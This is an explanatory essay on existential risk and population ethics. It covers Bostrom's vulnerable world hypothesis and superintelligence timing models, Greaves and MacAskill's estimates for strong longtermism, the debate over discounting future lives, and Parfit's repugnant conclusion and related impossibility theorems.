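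Bostrom's main example is an alternative history with "easy nukes". Real nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that few groups other than states could hope to do it. The physicists who first thought of a chain reaction could not have known this in advance. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a bomb by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly ban glass, metal and electricity, so sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, and then somebody else would destroy another.

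The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the world as it is now, and it has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve global problems that require states to cooperate. People have such varied motives that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would also harm them greatly.

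Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion), or the loss of half of world output for more than a decade. Deaths on that scale would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability. With "easy nukes", the danger comes from individuals and small groups, while with "safe first strike" it comes from powerful states. During the Cold War, each side kept some weapons that could survive a surprise attack, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If technology had made it easy to destroy all of an enemy's weapons at once, each side would have had a reason to attack before the other did, even if both preferred peace.

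In "worse global warming", Bostrom imagines a planet that warms far more than ours for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Everyone who burns fuel there gains a little and does a tiny amount of harm, but together they wreck civilisation without anyone acting aggressively.

In the last case, "surprising strangelets", nobody knows about the danger until it is too late. Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert any ordinary matter they touch, and some people worried that particle accelerator experiments could create them. Like the earlier fear of igniting the atmosphere, this one has not come true so far, but scientists do make serious mistakes when they calculate what an experiment will do. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the lithium isotopes.

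### Four responses and the danger of tyranny

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safer. People could restrict technological development, change the distribution of motives, make policing far better at preventing attacks, or establish effective global governance.

Bostrom thinks that stopping technological progress is neither realistic nor desirable. Slowing down the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is more promising, but researchers often can't tell in advance which kind a discovery will be. Changing people's motives is also inadequate because it would miss some people. If one person in a million would use an easy nuke, that is about 8,000 people worldwide, and even a programme that reformed 99 per cent of them would leave about 80.

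Bostrom therefore considers stronger policing and global governance. If almost anyone can destroy a city, the police must stop nearly every attempt before it succeeds, which requires knowing what people are doing in private. Better policing within countries would not stop two frightened governments from attacking each other, or make 190 governments cut their emissions, so those cases call for global governance. Neither measure directly protects against surprising strangelets, though a world authority could require more caution before risky experiments.

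To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. Software monitors the recordings and alerts an officer when it detects something suspicious. The name is plainly ironic, but Bostrom takes the possibility of such surveillance seriously.

The obvious objection, which also applies to Ord's plan for existential security, is that strong protective institutions could make a bad government permanent. Dictatorships have usually fallen because people conspired, soldiers changed sides or a foreign power intervened. Total surveillance would prevent the first two, and a world government would leave no foreign power to intervene. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* is one of several critical replies to Bostrom's paper.

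The objection is especially strong on Bostrom's own principles. Suppose that, without mass surveillance, devastation is 90 per cent likely, but civilisation would have a 95 per cent chance of recovering from it. The existential risk is then 4.5 per cent. If a surveillance state would prevent the devastation but had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, maxipok would favour rejecting it, even though well over a billion people would probably die. These numbers are invented, but they show that mass surveillance could be a mistake even if the hypothesis is true.

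Bostrom accepts much of this. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, and he says that even if it is, it gives only one reason for surveillance and global governance, which other reasons may outweigh. He also warns that a system built only for emergencies is dangerous, because a later government could switch it on. He still disagrees with many of his critics, who tend to treat a world without strong surveillance as the safe option, because he thinks nobody knows whether it is.

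### Superintelligence for people alive today

In most of this work, Bostrom judges technology by its effect on humanity as a whole over a very long time. He did so again in *Superintelligence* (2014), about how hard it might be to control a machine much cleverer than people. He ends the book by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". He changed perspective after *Deep Utopia* (2024), about how people might live once technology had solved their practical problems.

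In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence with the right goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

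His simplest model has only two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people have on average 40 years left. If it succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. When the probability of failure is *x*, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the original 40, the limit falls to 33 per cent. So the famous-sounding 97 per cent depends almost entirely on the hope of ending ageing. It also treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40, which Bostrom himself doubts. Few people, he notes, would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately.

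Nobody has to choose between now and never, so his next model allows for waiting. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die who could have been saved. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. The best time to launch, in years from now, is

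*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or immediately, if the formula gives a number below zero.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, so that *r* is about 0.105. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. Life expectancy is 700 years with an immediate launch and about 910 with the delayed one. Waiting another year would lower the risk by nearly two percentage points, but about 2.5 per cent of people would die before the launch. Since the launch would have had only a four-in-five chance of saving them, the gain and the loss are equal. If the risk starts at 20 per cent instead, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of eight months.

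The death rate in this model overstates the harm of waiting. A yearly rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to less than 1 per cent of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are young enough to have several decades left, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model assumes. A rough calculation with the real death rate gives a wait of more than fifteen years in the 50 per cent case, by which time the risk is below 10 per cent.

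In Bostrom's more elaborate models, safety research can go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it. In one of them, where the system is five years away and the initial risk is again 50 per cent, the best plan is to pause for about 16 months after it is ready. He sums up the general pattern as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly and then be ready to pause briefly before releasing it widely.

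He adds that the best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should usually prefer an earlier launch. He also says the models do not support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For instance, developers might move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

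Many readers still took the paper as a case for speed. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, used the words "we should go for it" in the headline of its summary. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has more to gain from an early launch than most people, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

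An online commenter on the paper objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled the whole future on a slim chance of immortality. This is a fair objection to using the model alone, since it counts only people who are already alive. It has less force against Bostrom, who replied that he doesn't think this perspective is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies.

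The 2026 paper is also less of a reversal than it seems, because it models a trade-off that Bostrom had already described in *Astronomical Waste*. There he considered a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive could hope to see the space age, he wrote, she would count extinction as the loss of about 40 years of life for each of six billion people, a huge disaster but one comparable to world poverty. But if there was even a 1 per cent chance that some of them would live long enough to benefit, she would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of their dying of old age first.

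Bostrom now focuses on a different perspective, and the choice of perspective greatly affects how long it is best to wait for superintelligence. Suppose the risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, but the future is valued as he valued it in 2003, when cutting risk by one percentage point was worth ten million years of delay. With no other dangers, the best wait would be about 170 years, by which time the risk would be about 1 in 100 million. If waiting also exposed humanity to other existential risks of 9 per cent a century, roughly Ord's figure without AI, and superintelligence would end those risks, the best wait would be about 40 years. Bostrom originally planned to analyse the timing from this impersonal perspective too, but he set the work aside and says it may never get done.

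## The case that the far future matters most

Bostrom's case for protecting the future began with the possibility of settling other stars and running minds as software. MacAskill later made a plainer case in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers. He argues that future people count morally, that there could be a great many of them, and that people alive today can make their lives go better.

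These premises are modest. If a company buries drums of poison that leak in 2150, the children who drink the water then will be as sick as children who drink it now, and the company could have prevented the leak by buying better drums. Humanity has about 5,000 years of recorded history, and if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years to go.

Together the three premises support longtermism, but strong longtermism, the claim that the far future matters more than everything else, also requires numerical estimates. A person could accept all three premises and still spend most of her money on fighting malaria.

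### What strong longtermism claims

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) gave numerical estimates for this argument in *The case for strong longtermism*. They count everything more than about a hundred years from now as the far future, and they defend one claim about value and another about duty.

The claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years. The claim about duty is that people ought to choose such options. Someone can believe the first claim without the second. For example, giving a kidney to a stranger usually does more good than keeping it, but few people think everyone has to give one.

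Greaves and MacAskill use "the most important decisions" to mean how a society or donor spends money that can go to any cause, and which career a person chooses. They judge these decisions by their prospects, given what people know at the time, so a decision can be good even if it turns out badly.

The obvious objection is that the effects of most actions fade. A library built this year, for example, will probably make no predictable difference to anyone in 10,000 years. Greaves and MacAskill agree that many effects fade this way, but they look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, conditions that last for an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans won't evolve a second time. If people can change the odds that the world enters a bad persistent state instead of a good one, the effect of their action doesn't fade.

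### The estimates behind the claim

To measure how much good money can do in the near future, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. At that rate, $100 saves about 0.025 lives. They then estimate how much good $100 would do for the far future if a society spent it on reducing the risks from asteroids, pandemics or AI.

| Step | Figure |
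|---|---|
| Chance that a pandemic causes extinction in the next 100 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| Share of that risk removed by spending $250 billion on health systems | 1 per cent |
| Fall in the chance of extinction | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Fall for each $100 spent | about 1.8 × 10^-16 |
| Expected number of future lives | 10^24 |
| **Future lives saved for each $100** | **about 200 million** |

The first figure is an average of two estimates from an earlier paper, whose three methods gave results from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. The 1 per cent comes from the same paper, which treats it as very cautious. The number of future lives matters far more than either figure. Greaves and MacAskill defend 10^24 by pointing out that even a 0.01 per cent chance of humans filling the Milky Way would add 10^32 lives to the expected total. They recognise that tiny chances of wild scenarios could dominate the result,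 so they repeat the calculation with 10^18 lives and with 10^14, which is ten billion people a century on Earth for a million years.

| Far-future lives saved for each $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

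If the future holds 10^14 lives, asteroid work saves far fewer lives per dollar than bednets, and pandemic work saves slightly fewer. Pandemic work breaks even at about 1.4 × 10^14 lives. Using Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics would give about 13 lives per $100 even for the smallest future, though his figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe, not just extinction.

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, well below the median answer of 5 per cent in a survey of AI researchers. They also assume that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion, which does more good than spending it on bednets if there are more than 25 billion lives to protect, only two and a half centuries' worth of people. If we count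 only the eight billion people alive now, $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third of what it would save if spent on nets.

Anyone who trusts these inputs hardly needs to count the far future to find AI safety worth funding. The 1 per cent is the weak input. It is Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate, and they say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. Even with the smallest future, the estimate would have to be more than 4,000 times too high for nets to win, but nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys, and some of the work could backfire. They reply that it would be too pessimistic to think success no more likely than harm.

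The estimate also depends on how much other people already spend. In 2021 the only large foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it, so another billion dollars might have done a lot. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. They name these cost-effectiveness figures, cluelessness and fanaticism as the weakest points in their case.

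### Does a later life count for less?

All of these estimates give a death in half a million years the same weight as a death tomorrow. Economists who advise governments usually give later costs and benefits less weight, and the standard tool for deciding how much less is the social discount rate. This is the lowest riskless return that a project must earn to be worth paying for out of today's consumption. The British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey gave a formula for it in 1928:

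*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, which includes health and leisure as well as things people buy. The term *η* (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if *η* is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The last term, *δ* (delta), is the rate of pure time preference, which counts welfare for less only because it comes later.

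The best-known dispute about the formula is between the British economist Nicholas Stern and the American economist William Nordhaus, over how fast to cut carbon emissions. Stern set *δ* at 0.1 per cent and *η* at 1, and expected growth of about 1.3 per cent a year. Nordhaus set *δ* at 1.5 per cent and *η* at 2. With the same growth, their rates are

Stern: 0.1 + (1 × 1.3) = 1.4 per cent

Nordhaus: 1.5 + (2 × 1.3) = 4.1 per cent.

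At Stern's discount rate, preventing $1 million of damage a hundred years from now is worth about $250,000 today, compared with about $18,000 at Nordhaus's.

Only part of this disagreement bears on whether future people count. The *ηg* part of the formula discounts money because future people will probably be richer and need it less, and a longtermist can accept that. If our descendants turned out to be poorer than us, the same term would make a dollar for them worth more than a dollar today. Stern's 0.1 per cent stands for the chance that humanity dies out before the benefit arrives, so it isn't a preference for the present either. Over a century it adds up to a risk of about 10 per cent, so Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 would justify a somewhat higher rate.

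Pure time preference is different because it discounts welfare itself, including lives, and the discount compounds. At 1 per cent a year, one death now counts as much as 1.01^500, or about 145, deaths in 500 years. At Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent, it counts as much as about 1,710.

The economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit criticised discounting future lives in a 1992 paper. They asked readers to imagine learning at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one death in Cleopatra's time outweighs about 700 million deaths today, so discounting might imply that her dessert was worth the reader's death.

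Their main argument is that the usual reasons for discounting are about something other than time. Distant effects are often less certain, but then we should discount them for that uncertainty. If engineers are sure that a waste tank will leak in 300 years, the delay doesn't make the leak less likely. Future people may be richer, but the formula already accounts for that in *ηg*.

Another common reason for pure time preference is that, without it, people would have to sacrifice too much for later generations. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, in one simple model without it, people should save at least two-thirds of their income, which he called unacceptable. Parfit replied that this shows a limit on how much a generation must give up. People can accept such a limit and still hold that a child's pain in 2500 matters as much as a child's pain today.

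The best defence of pure time preference appeals to partiality, and Mogensen develops it in detail in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*. A father may care more about his daughter than about a stranger without thinking the stranger has lower moral status. The next generation is made up of our children, the one after that is made up of our grandchildren, and so on, so perhaps we may care a little less about each generation than about the one before. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

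Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when someone is inflicting grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe. If a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, many would turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but the case against turning it is much stronger if that person is your own child.

Another problem is that, for each of us, most future people will be someone else's descendants. A Norwegian with no family in Bangladesh is as much a stranger to a Bangladeshi alive now as to one born in 2300, so kinship gives her no reason to prefer helping the first. Mogensen replies that climate policy is a decision for everyone now alive, acting together, and that from this shared point of view the whole next generation is "our children".

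Yet kinship can't justify a constant discount rate like Nordhaus's. The extra concern we owe our relatives may shrink to nothing over the generations, but we still owe distant descendants the concern we owe any stranger. Nordhaus's rate discounts welfare in 500 years by a factor of 1,710, which would be fair only if we also valued one of our own people above 1,710 strangers alive today. Mogensen calls this an excessive degree of clan loyalty. He thinks the weight on future welfare should probably never fall below about 1/500.

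Whether strong longtermism holds depends on this difference. If every future life in Greaves and MacAskill's estimates counts for only 1/500 of a present one, pandemic work with 10^18 future lives still does about 14 times as much good as bednets, and AI work does more good than bednets even with 10^14. But at a steady discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a future of ten billion people a century, lasting for ever, counts for only as much as ten billion lives today. Bednets then do more than 10,000 times as much good as pandemic work, and more good than AI work too. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest steady rate would defeat their argument.

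They can point out that moral philosophers, including opponents of utilitarianism such as John Rawls, nearly all agree that the rate should be zero. Economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill report that Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed academic economists who specialise in social discounting, and 38 per cent favoured a zero rate.

### Saving the future or improving it

The pandemic and asteroid estimates measure the value of preventing extinction. People could also help the far future by improving the world that survives. Even someone who doubts that adding happy people makes things better can agree that, if a large population will exist either way, its members should live well.

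Greaves and MacAskill's example is a dictatorship that gains a long lead in building superintelligence. AI police and soldiers could keep the dictator in power for life, and he could then hand power to an AI that shared his goals. Because software can copy itself, that AI could rule indefinitely.

*What We Owe the Future* treats this as one form of value lock-in, an event that makes one set of values last for an extremely long time. MacAskill finds an earlier attempt in ancient China. Li Si's king unified the country in 221 BC, and his government then tried to stamp out every competing school of thought. The dynasty fell within about 15 years. A later dynasty adopted Confucianism, which remained the official doctrine for most of the next two thousand years.

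Even the Confucian order eventually ended, so the history shows only that rulers want to keep a society's values from changing and sometimes succeed for a long time. The claim that they could do so for millions of years depends entirely on AI and on one group getting so far ahead that no rival can undo its work.

MacAskill also thinks that good values are more fragile than they look. He argues that economic progress did not make the end of slavery inevitable, and that the abolitionist campaign, which a small number of Quakers began, could easily have failed. A world government that locked in its values in 1700 would probably have locked in slavery. Since people today may be just as wrong about something, he wants them to avoid locking in any values yet, including their own, and to leave different societies free to experiment and argue. His proposal is close to Ord's long reflection.

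In 2025 MacAskill went further in a series of essays called *Better Futures*, for the research organisation Forethought. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is roughly as urgent as making sure that it survives. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, put the argument into a simple model:

value of the future = *S* × *F*.

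*S*, or Surviving, is the probability that humanity gets through this century without losing nearly all the future's value. *F*, or Flourishing, is how good the future will be on average if it does, on a scale where 1 is the best future humanity could achieve.

According to *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill's own view is close to a Surviving value (*S*) above 80 per cent and a Flourishing value (*F*) below 10 per cent. If *S* is exactly 80 per cent and *F* exactly 10 per cent, the future has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every existential risk would raise that to 0.1, while making the surviving world as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.8. One more percentage point of Flourishing therefore adds eight times as much expected value as one more point of Surviving.

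The argument depends on the 10 per cent figure, which seems very low for a world that has avoided catastrophe. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse reply that a future can go wrong in many ways at once. Suppose its value is the product of four things: how people share power, how they treat digital minds, what they do with the rest of the galaxy, and whether they have a good idea of what makes a life worth living. A future that achieves half of what is possible on each would have only 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent, of the value of the best outcome.

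That is a reason to take low figures seriously, but the figure here is low mostly because the four parts are multiplied. If they were added instead, the same future would be worth 50 per cent. *F* would then be 0.5, and a point of Flourishing would be worth only 1.6 times as much as a point of Surviving. A reader who thinks that a free, prosperous and peaceful world already has most of the value of the best one should go on putting survival first, much as maxipok recommends.

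Some of the disagreement is also about definitions. Under Ord's definition, a world whose values are permanently fixed, and which achieves only a tenth of its potential as a result, may already count as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Trammell reserve that term for a near-total loss, so they treat such a world as a failure of flourishing rather than survival.

MacAskill thinks Flourishing is more neglected than Surviving but probably harder to work on. The added difficulty could easily cancel the eightfold advantage. A government that wants fewer pandemics can buy vaccines and air filters and count them, but it is much less clear what it could buy to improve a civilisation's values a thousand years from now.

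### From value to duty

Even if the best thing to do is whatever most helps the far future, people might not be obliged to do it. Utilitarians think they are, because everyone ought to do what is best. But most people think they may keep some of their money and time for themselves, and that some acts are wrong whatever good they do.

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the duty follows anyway, because such limits give way when enough is at stake. In wartime, for instance, people often have to give up luxuries, leave their families and risk their lives. They conclude that people ought to choose an option close to the best when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the act breaks no serious moral rule. Moving a donation from one charity to another meets all these conditions. Terror does not meet them, and Greaves and MacAskill deny that the French Revolution's good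 long-term results, if it had any, would justify the guillotine, partly because France could have become a democracy without it.

Karri Heikkinen, responding to an earlier version of the paper, challenges its way of adding up benefits. Many people would save one person's life rather than cure a mild headache in any number of others, because no headache sufferer has a complaint as strong as the dying person's. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on nets would save about 250,000 lives. The same sum spent on AI safety would raise each future person's chance of escaping a catastrophe by about 1 in 100,000. Someone who compares complaints one at a time may well choose the nets, however many future people there are. Heikkinen thinks the conflict is so deep that strong longtermists would do better to argue against such views than to accommodate them.

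Greaves and MacAskill reply that this way of thinking would excuse too much. A Briton who joined the army in 1940 made almost no difference to any particular person's chances, but many people think he had a duty to join. Greaves and MacAskill admit in a footnote that the comparison is imperfect, since he was not giving up a chance to save many identified people. This difference matters less than it seems, because a donor who buys bednets usually doesn't know whose lives the nets will save.

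A large academic collection, *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), has since brought together supporters and critics of the argument, beginning with the strong longtermists' paper. Three chapters criticise the claim about duty. Emma Curran writes on the complaints of future people, Charlotte Unruh argues against a duty to make the future go best, and Stefan Riedener looks for reasons to care less about people in the far future.

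Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the argument may be more secure for institutions than for individuals. Greaves and MacAskill's figures give one reason to agree. By their estimate, a government that spends $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and nobody thinks it foolish to guard against much smaller dangers. A $10,000 donation lowers it by 1 in 10 billion, and people rarely base decisions on a chance that small.

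Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, find that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is true. Asteroid detection shows how much the two could differ. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on finding most of the large asteroids near the Earth. On the estimate of 10^18 future lives, each $100 of that did as much good as saving 500 lives. Finding the rest could cost another $1.2 billion, and on the same estimate each $100 would do as much good as saving 0.3 lives. Once astronomers have found them all, the next billion dollars might do more good if spent on bednets.

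## The view that more happy lives make a better world

In their estimates, Greaves and MacAskill give a future life saved the same value as a life saved today. This fits most easily with the total view, which holds that the better of two outcomes is the one with more total welfare. To find the total, you rate each life by how well it goes for the person living it, then add up the ratings of everyone who ever lives. A life rated 0 is neutral, a life above 0 is worth living, and a life below 0 is worse than no life at all.

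On this view, Parfit was right that a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99 per cent of people, because it also prevents all the lives that could have followed. Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate is 10^14 future lives, or about 12,500 for each person alive now. But if misery would outweigh happiness in the future as a whole, the total view implies that extinction would be better.

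*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that worthwhile lives are good and that more of a good thing is better. Many good things matter less as we get more of them. An extra $100 matters little to a millionaire because it adds little to her welfare. But that can't be a reason for welfare itself to matter less as the total grows. Huemer also points out that nearly everyone thinks it is bad to create a person who would live in pain, so by analogy it should be good to create one who would live happily. People who accept the procreation asymmetry reject this analogy.

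### From ten billion happy people to two trillion

Suppose there are two possible populations. The first has 10 billion people with wonderful lives, at welfare level 100. The second has 2 trillion people at level 1, whose small pleasures only just outweigh their troubles. Their totals are

10 billion × 100 = 1 trillion

2 trillion × 1 = 2 trillion.

On the total view, the second population is better. Making the first group happier doesn't change this if the second group can also grow. At level 1,000, the first group's total is 10 trillion, but 11 trillion people at level 1 would have a higher total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes Parfit's original statement of the conclusion it is named after, which is that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely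 worth living would be better, if other things are equal.

The words "if other things are equal" make the problem hard to escape. Someone who cares about freedom and justice as well as welfare still has to say which of two equally free and just populations is better. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, therefore treat the problem as one for every moral theory on which welfare matters at all when other things are equal, not just for utilitarians.

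### The mere addition paradox

Parfit also showed that people can reach the repugnant conclusion without starting from the total view. His argument compares three populations.

In A, 10 billion people live at level 100. A+ contains the same people, just as happy, and another 10 billion at level 50 on a planet so distant that neither group knows about the other. Nobody in A+ is worse off than in A, and the extra people have good lives, so it is hard to believe that adding them made things worse.

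In B, the same 20 billion people all live at level 80. Each person in the first group has lost 20 points, and each person in the second has gained 30. Average welfare has risen from 75 to 80, the total has risen too, and everyone is now equal, so B seems better than A+. But if B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B can't be worse than A, even though B differs from A only in having more people, all with lower welfare.

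The same reasoning leads from B to a population of 40 billion at level 64, and so on. After 21 rounds there are about 21 quadrillion people, each at a level below 1.

Parfit noticed a gap in this argument. A+ might be no worse than A without being better or exactly as good, because the two may not be precisely comparable. A long series of steps that are each "no worse" could then still lead to a worse population. Huemer closes the gap by making the original people slightly happier at the first step. His example starts with a million people, but the method also works for the two populations above.

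| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 101, plus 1.99 trillion at 0.4 | about 1.8 trillion | about 0.9 |
| Z | The same 2 trillion as in A+, all at 1 | 2 trillion | 1 |

A+ is now better than A for everyone in A, and the extra people in A+ have lives worth living. Z has the same people as A+, with higher total and average welfare and no inequality. If A+ is better than A and Z is better than A+, then Z is better than A.

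### What it costs to escape

Anyone who rejects Z must reject the first step, reject the second, or deny that the two can be joined, and philosophers have tried all three.

On the average view, an outcome is better if its average welfare is higher, so the first step makes things much worse, because the average falls from 100 to about 0.9. But the view has its own problems. If a million people live at level 100, adding another million at level 50 would lower the average to 75, while adding a thousand people in torment, at level −100, would lower it only to 99.8. The average view therefore implies that it is better to create the thousand tormented people than the million happy ones, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. The view also makes the value of having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since they are part of the average, and Parfit objected that research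 in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether to have a child.

Some theories give extra lives nearly their full value when the population is small and less value as it grows. They avoid the repugnant conclusion, but the best-known versions behave like the average view in large populations and so have the same problems.

On critical-level views, adding a life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds some level above zero. If that level is 10, each life contributes its welfare minus 10. The people in Z then contribute −9 each and those in A contribute 90 each, so A is much better. But a person in torment at −100 contributes −110, while thirteen people with lives just worth living, at level 1, contribute −117 in total. The view therefore implies that it would be better to create the tormented person than the other thirteen. Huemer points out that for any world full of tormented people,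 the view counts a big enough world of people with slightly good lives as worse.

The choice of critical level also matters. If the level is 10, a population of more than 900 billion people at level 11 is better than A, which many people will find almost as repugnant as the original. Raising the level to 50 avoids that result, but it implies that a person at level 40, whose life is well worth living, makes the world worse by existing.

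The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels question whether "better than" is transitive, meaning that if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z must be better than A. They give a similar case within a single life. An hour of ecstasy is worse than a much longer pleasure that is slightly less intense, which is worse than a still longer and slightly milder one. Repeated enough times, these steps lead to a faint pleasure that lasts for aeons, which they judge worse than the hour of ecstasy. They conclude that a series of improvements can end in something worse than the start.

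This lets someone accept both steps in the table and still prefer A to Z, but her preferences are then circular. If she has A, she should pay a little to swap it for A+, a little more to swap A+ for Z, and more again to get back to A. Rachels and some others reply that it isn't always rational to choose the better of two options. Another argument against circular rankings doesn't involve choices. Suppose four unrelated outcomes form a circle, with P better than Q, Q better than R, R better than S, and S better than P. Having both P and R would be better than having both Q and S, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But having both Q and S would also be better than having both P and R, because Q is better than R and S is better than P.

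Parfit's own preferred solution was perfectionism, the view that losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse even if people gain a great deal overall. His example was a world that loses Mozart's music. He admitted that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, which makes it hard to explain why no amount of Haydn could make up for the loss. Perfectionism could also imply that letting a few people hear Mozart matters more than feeding millions, and even Parfit sometimes thought the view was crazy.

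### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no theory can avoid all such costs. His theorems list conditions that almost everyone accepts and show that no ranking of populations can meet them all. One that he published in 2011 has five:

1. If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
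2. Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones can make up for a slight loss to one person.
3. Bringing enough badly-off people up to nearly the level of one well-off person can make up for a slight loss to her.
4. Some number of bad lives is so bad that adding them is never better than adding good lives, however many good lives there are and however slight their happiness.
5. Some population of excellent lives is so good that adding it is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones.

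The average and critical-level views break the fourth condition. The total view meets the first four but breaks the fifth. Suppose 10 billion people live in torment at level −100 and 3 trillion live at level 1. Their total wellbeing is 2 trillion, twice that of population A, so on the total view this world is better than A, where 10 billion people live wonderful lives and nobody suffers. Philosophers call this the very repugnant conclusion, and it is much harder to accept than the original repugnant conclusion.

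According to *One more axiological impossibility theorem* (2009), all the earlier theorems included a condition that rules out the repugnant conclusion, so a person could escape them by accepting that conclusion. The fifth condition above is weaker. People can accept the repugnant conclusion and still refuse to let slight pleasures outweigh torment, but then they must give up one of the other four conditions.

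Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does climate change policy depend importantly on population ethics*, describe a worry that this raises: if our considered moral beliefs contradict each other, at least one of them is false, and perhaps no moral theory can be justified. That conclusion is too hasty, because someone who gives up one of the conditions has a consistent view again, though the theorem doesn't show which one to give up.

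### The case for accepting it

Huemer would give up the intuition that A is better than Z because he thinks we have good reasons to distrust it. When people compare the two worlds, they tend to imagine living in each, and they would naturally prefer A. But this ignores how many people get to live, which is the point in dispute.

People also have trouble imagining large numbers. A million and a billion feel much the same, so the size of Z's population, its one great advantage, has little effect on our feelings. We also underestimate how small amounts add up. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people would guess less than a hundred feet. Finally, it is hard to picture a life at level 1 without imagining it as slightly bad. Some philosophers think that comfortable people in rich countries typically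 have lives only barely worth living, in which case Z might look fairly familiar.

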